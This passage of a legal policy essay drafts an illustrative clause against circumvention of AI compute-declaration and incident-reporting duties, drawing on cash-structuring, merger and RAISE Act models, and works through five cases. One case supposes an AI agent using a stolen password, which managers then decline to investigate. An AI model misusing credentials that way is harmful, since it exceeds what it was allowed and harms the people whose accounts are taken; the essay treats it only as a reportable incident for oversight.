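The outcome is hard to predict because the judge has to work out what the examples have in common. Ziemnick (2025) notes in *The Association Game* that judges struggle to find this theme, and that some scholars think the search lets them bring in their own policy views. He wants judges to identify the theme clearly. A drafter can spare them the search by stating the theme in the statute.

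### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, not existing law. It assumes an Act that requires a compute declaration for every model above 10^26 operations and a report of every serious incident. The words in italics name the legal model for each part.

1. *Duties protected, as in the American cash-reporting law.* This section protects the duty to file a compute declaration and the duty to file an incident report.
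2. *Counting, after the European Commission's guidelines.* A model's training compute includes all the training behind its weights, whoever carried it out. Affiliates count as one developer. So do persons who agree to train a model together before any of them has finished its share. One declaration is enough for all of them. A person who trains an unrelated developer's model further owes the protected duties only if the further training uses more than one-third as much compute as the original.
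3. *Disregard, after the American merger rule but without its purpose test.* The regulator must ignore a step if a protected duty would apply without it and the step makes no substantial difference to the finished model, to who controls it or to what happened in an incident. If the step is an order not to investigate a suspected incident, the regulator must treat the developer as knowing what its staff would otherwise have found. The developer must then file, whatever its reasons for the step.
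4. *Examples, after the law on drug paraphernalia.* Steps under Part 3 include the following acts, but the list does not limit that part: (a) dividing the training of one model between persons or periods; (b) giving a model or an incident a misleading name or description; (c) ordering staff not to record or investigate a suspected incident; (d) destroying records of training or of a suspected incident. The regulator may add to the list by regulation.
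5. *Prohibition, after the law on structuring cash.* A developer must not commit circumvention. "Circumvention" means doing an act listed in Part 4 with the avoidance of a declaration or report as one of its main purposes, if that declaration or report is due or would be due without the act. A court may impose a civil penalty of up to 3% of the annual revenue of the developer and its affiliates.
6. *Real changes of plan, after the OECD's apartment example.* Parts 3 and 5 do not apply to a decision to train a smaller model, stop early or abandon a project, whatever the reason. If the developer later continues, the earlier compute counts.
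7. *Advance rulings, after the FTC's advice on mergers.* A developer may describe a planned arrangement to the regulator and ask whether a protected duty applies. The regulator must answer within 30 days. The answer binds the regulator and the Attorney General if the description was complete and remains accurate. Asking does not suspend any duty.
8. *Correction, after the vehicle-safety law.* A declaration is due two weeks, and an incident report 72 hours, after the developer knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the duty applies. A developer that misses the deadline or files a wrong figure through an honest mistake owes no penalty if it corrects the mistake within the same period after discovering it, and before the regulator asks about it.
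9. *Review, after the RAISE Act.* The regulator must publish recommended changes to this section every year.

### One list, two uses

British drafters usually write "means" when a definition is complete and "includes" when it only clarifies or extends a word's ordinary meaning, according to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel. The clause needs both. Under Part 3 it uses "includes", because the list only gives examples. The list follows a general test whose theme is spelled out, so a court has less room to narrow the test as in *Fischer*. For penalties the clause uses "means", because the list is complete.

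A developer that uses a truly new device can't be liable for circumvention. It would still have to file, and the regulator could add the device to the list for future cases. This drawback seems acceptable because the developer had no warning that the act could bring a penalty.

The power to add to the list has to be explicit. US federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that Congress can still let an agency define a term, but should do so in clear words. The paper also warns against making the power too narrow. Beginning in the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Officials had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary computers got faster, and eventually the measure stopped working, which left the controls ineffective at best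 for several years. A regulator that can change only the number 10^26 could face the same problem, so legislators might also let it revise the counting method in Part 2.

Exclusions need their own part of the clause. If real changes of plan were exempt only from the penalty, the regulator could still "ignore" a developer's decision to stop early and demand a declaration for operations that nobody carried out.

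*Legislative drafting* (2026), published by the same British office, gives a worked example of a reporting duty with a threshold. A fictional government wants businesses with a turnover of at least £1 million to report how much fizzy pineapple drink they sell. The drafter points out that the bill measures turnover in the same year as the sales, so a business can't be sure at the start of the year whether it will have to report, and suggests using an earlier accounting period.

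New York already does this for revenue, but it wouldn't work for compute because the threshold applies to a training run that may still be in progress. Part 8 therefore starts the filing period when the developer has reason to think the duty applies.

The drafter of the pineapple bill also doubts that a maximum penalty of £2,000 is enough, since a large business might prefer paying it to complying. The drafter suggests a percentage of turnover instead, and asks how a business could appeal. Part 5 uses a percentage and has a court impose the penalty. A legislature that let the regulator impose penalties directly would have to add a right of appeal.

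### Asking first and correcting later

An advance ruling is useful only if the developer can rely on it. The European Commission encourages informal contact with its AI Office while a model is in training, but doesn't promise a binding answer in its guidelines. The US Internal Revenue Service gives binding answers, called private letter rulings, though only the taxpayer who asked can rely on one.

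Binding answers need limits, and the Commission's procedure for a related question offers a model. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially or the decision turns out to rest on misleading information, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it first sends the provider a draft and hears its objections, a step that Part 7 could add with little extra work.

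The regulator's silence should not count as approval, because an overworked office would then exempt companies by accident. Whether the regulator should publish its answers is less clear. Other developers would learn from anonymised answers how it reads the law, but also which workarounds it allows. Publication is probably still better, because otherwise a few law firms will collect the answers and sell the knowledge.

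New York might not need a new statute to start issuing rulings. The legislature authorised the new office to make whatever rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act, and those could include a procedure for issuing them. But the Attorney General brings the main penalty cases, and a ruling from the office probably wouldn't bind her, so Part 7 names both her and the office.

The RAISE Act also contains parts of a correction rule. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident may file an amended report, and the daily penalty for false information in a disclosure statement stops growing once the developer corrects the statement. But unlike Part 8, the Act doesn't protect a developer that finds and corrects its own mistake before the regulator asks. Without that cut-off, a developer could leave a known error uncorrected until somebody noticed it.

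The yearly review could again follow New York's model, where the office's annual report must include any changes it recommends to the Act. An expiry date, a stronger measure that legislators sometimes use, would suit this clause badly because a developer could time a large project to begin just after the clause lapsed.

### Five cases

The table gives the result of each case under the counting rule, the disregard rule and the prohibition.

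| Case | Counting rule (Part 2) | Disregard rule (Part 3) | Penalty for circumvention (Part 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subsidiaries each train half of one model | One project; they must declare it | Not needed | Only if avoiding the declaration was a main purpose |
| A firm stops at 9 × 10^25 operations to save money, and an email welcomes the avoided filing | Below the threshold; no declaration | Does not apply to a real change of plan | None |
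| Managers tell staff not to investigate a suspected incident | Not relevant | The firm must report any incident that its staff would have found | Yes, if there was an incident and avoiding the report was a main purpose |
| An honest estimate of 9.7 × 10^25 proves to be 1.02 × 10^26 | Above the threshold; the firm must declare | Not needed | None |
| A firm buys a base model of 9 × 10^25 from an unrelated company and adds 2 × 10^25 | Above the threshold, but the buyer added too little to owe a declaration | Does not apply to a real sale | None |

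**Two subsidiaries.** If two subsidiaries each use 8 × 10^25 operations and one of them merges the results, the work counts as a single project under Part 2. The regulator needs to know who files, or each subsidiary may wait for the other. When a consortium has a model built, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case. Part 2 instead sets a fixed rule: one declaration satisfies the duty for both subsidiaries, and if none arrives, both are late.

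The answer is less satisfying if the subsidiaries never merge their halves and the parent sells them as one product that sends each request to one model or the other. Under the counting rule, these are two models, each below the threshold. The regulator could try the disregard rule but would probably lose, because two separate models are different from one large one. Legislators could change this result by counting all the models in a product together. But many chatbots send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger one, so a company with several modest models could cross the threshold without having trained a powerful one.

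**The firm that stopped.** Suppose the board had approved a first stage of 9 × 10^25 operations while still considering a second of 3 × 10^25, and then decided against the second. No declaration would fall due. The email would be good evidence of purpose, but purpose doesn't matter when the firm has given up the extra training. If the board had approved both stages at the start, the firm would have owed a declaration within two weeks, and stopping later would not excuse its failure to file.

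Some people will dislike this result, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations may be nearly as capable as one just above the threshold. The result would be the same if the firm had stopped purely to avoid the paperwork. A power to designate dangerous models below the threshold, like the Commission's, would reverse the result for those models. But developers would lose the certainty of a fixed number, and the regulator would have to pay for people who can test models.

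**The suspected incident.** Suppose an alert suggests that an agent has used a stolen password, and managers tell the security team not to investigate until after a product launch. If the alert is enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, the 72-hour reporting period has already started and the managers' order doesn't stop it. If it isn't enough, Part 3 treats the firm as knowing what the team would have found. The regulator can work that out from the logs if they still exist.

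The penalty is harder to establish. The managers will say they cared about the launch, not the report. The regulator could check whether the team investigated similar alerts that week, and whether anyone reopened this one after the launch.

If the alert turns out to be a false alarm, the managers wrongly escape a penalty because no report was ever due. They took the same risk as managers who hid a real break-in. Deleting the condition in Part 5 that a report is or would be due would make them liable. The change would burden security teams, which close many alerts without a full investigation and might have to record a reason for each. The purpose test would protect most of these teams, so legislators should probably make this change for incidents.

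**The honest estimate.** The firm's figure was about 5% too low, well within the 30% margin the Commission allows. The firm must declare the model within two weeks of having reason to believe the total will pass 10^26, and it owes no penalty if it meets that deadline. Its best evidence of honesty is a record made before training. The National Law Review advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum on whether the RAISE Act covers them, and the Commission expects providers to document their method and its uncertainties.

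However, the regulator may learn of the model very late. If the run takes 100 days at a steady pace, it passes 10^26 only about two days before the end. A firm that first notices at that point can file 12 days after training ends and still be on time.

Legislators could instead require a provisional notice for every planned run above about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, because a 30% overrun would take such a run past the threshold. This would reverse the answer for the firm that stopped at 9 × 10^25 as well, since it would have had to file a notice before it began. The threshold for making any report to the regulator would in effect fall by almost a quarter. That might be justified if the notice were one page long and carried no further duties.

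**The purchased base model.** Neither company has to declare the finished model, even though it took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. This gap in Part 2 comes from the Commission's one-third rule. A declaration would be required if the two companies had agreed on the further training before the seller finished, because Part 2 would then count them as one developer.

The outcome could also differ if the seller kept the weights and let the buyer train the model through an online service. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, so the seller may count as having done the extra training itself and would then have to declare the total.

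The gap remains for a plain sale. The fine-tuning test in California's vetoed SB 1047 wouldn't close the gap, because it applied only to base models already above the threshold and required at least 3 × 10^25 further operations.

A better change would be to add a second test to Part 2, under which a buyer also owes the duties if it takes a model past the threshold by adding at least 10^25 operations. That much training costs about $14 million, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour on chips running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, so no student would trigger the duties by accident. But the buyer would need to know how much compute went into the base model. Sellers often keep this secret, so the law would have to make them disclose it. A buyer could still avoid the duties by adding slightly less than 10^25 operations, but the undeclared model could then exceed the threshold by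 at most a tenth, compared with a third under the clause as written.
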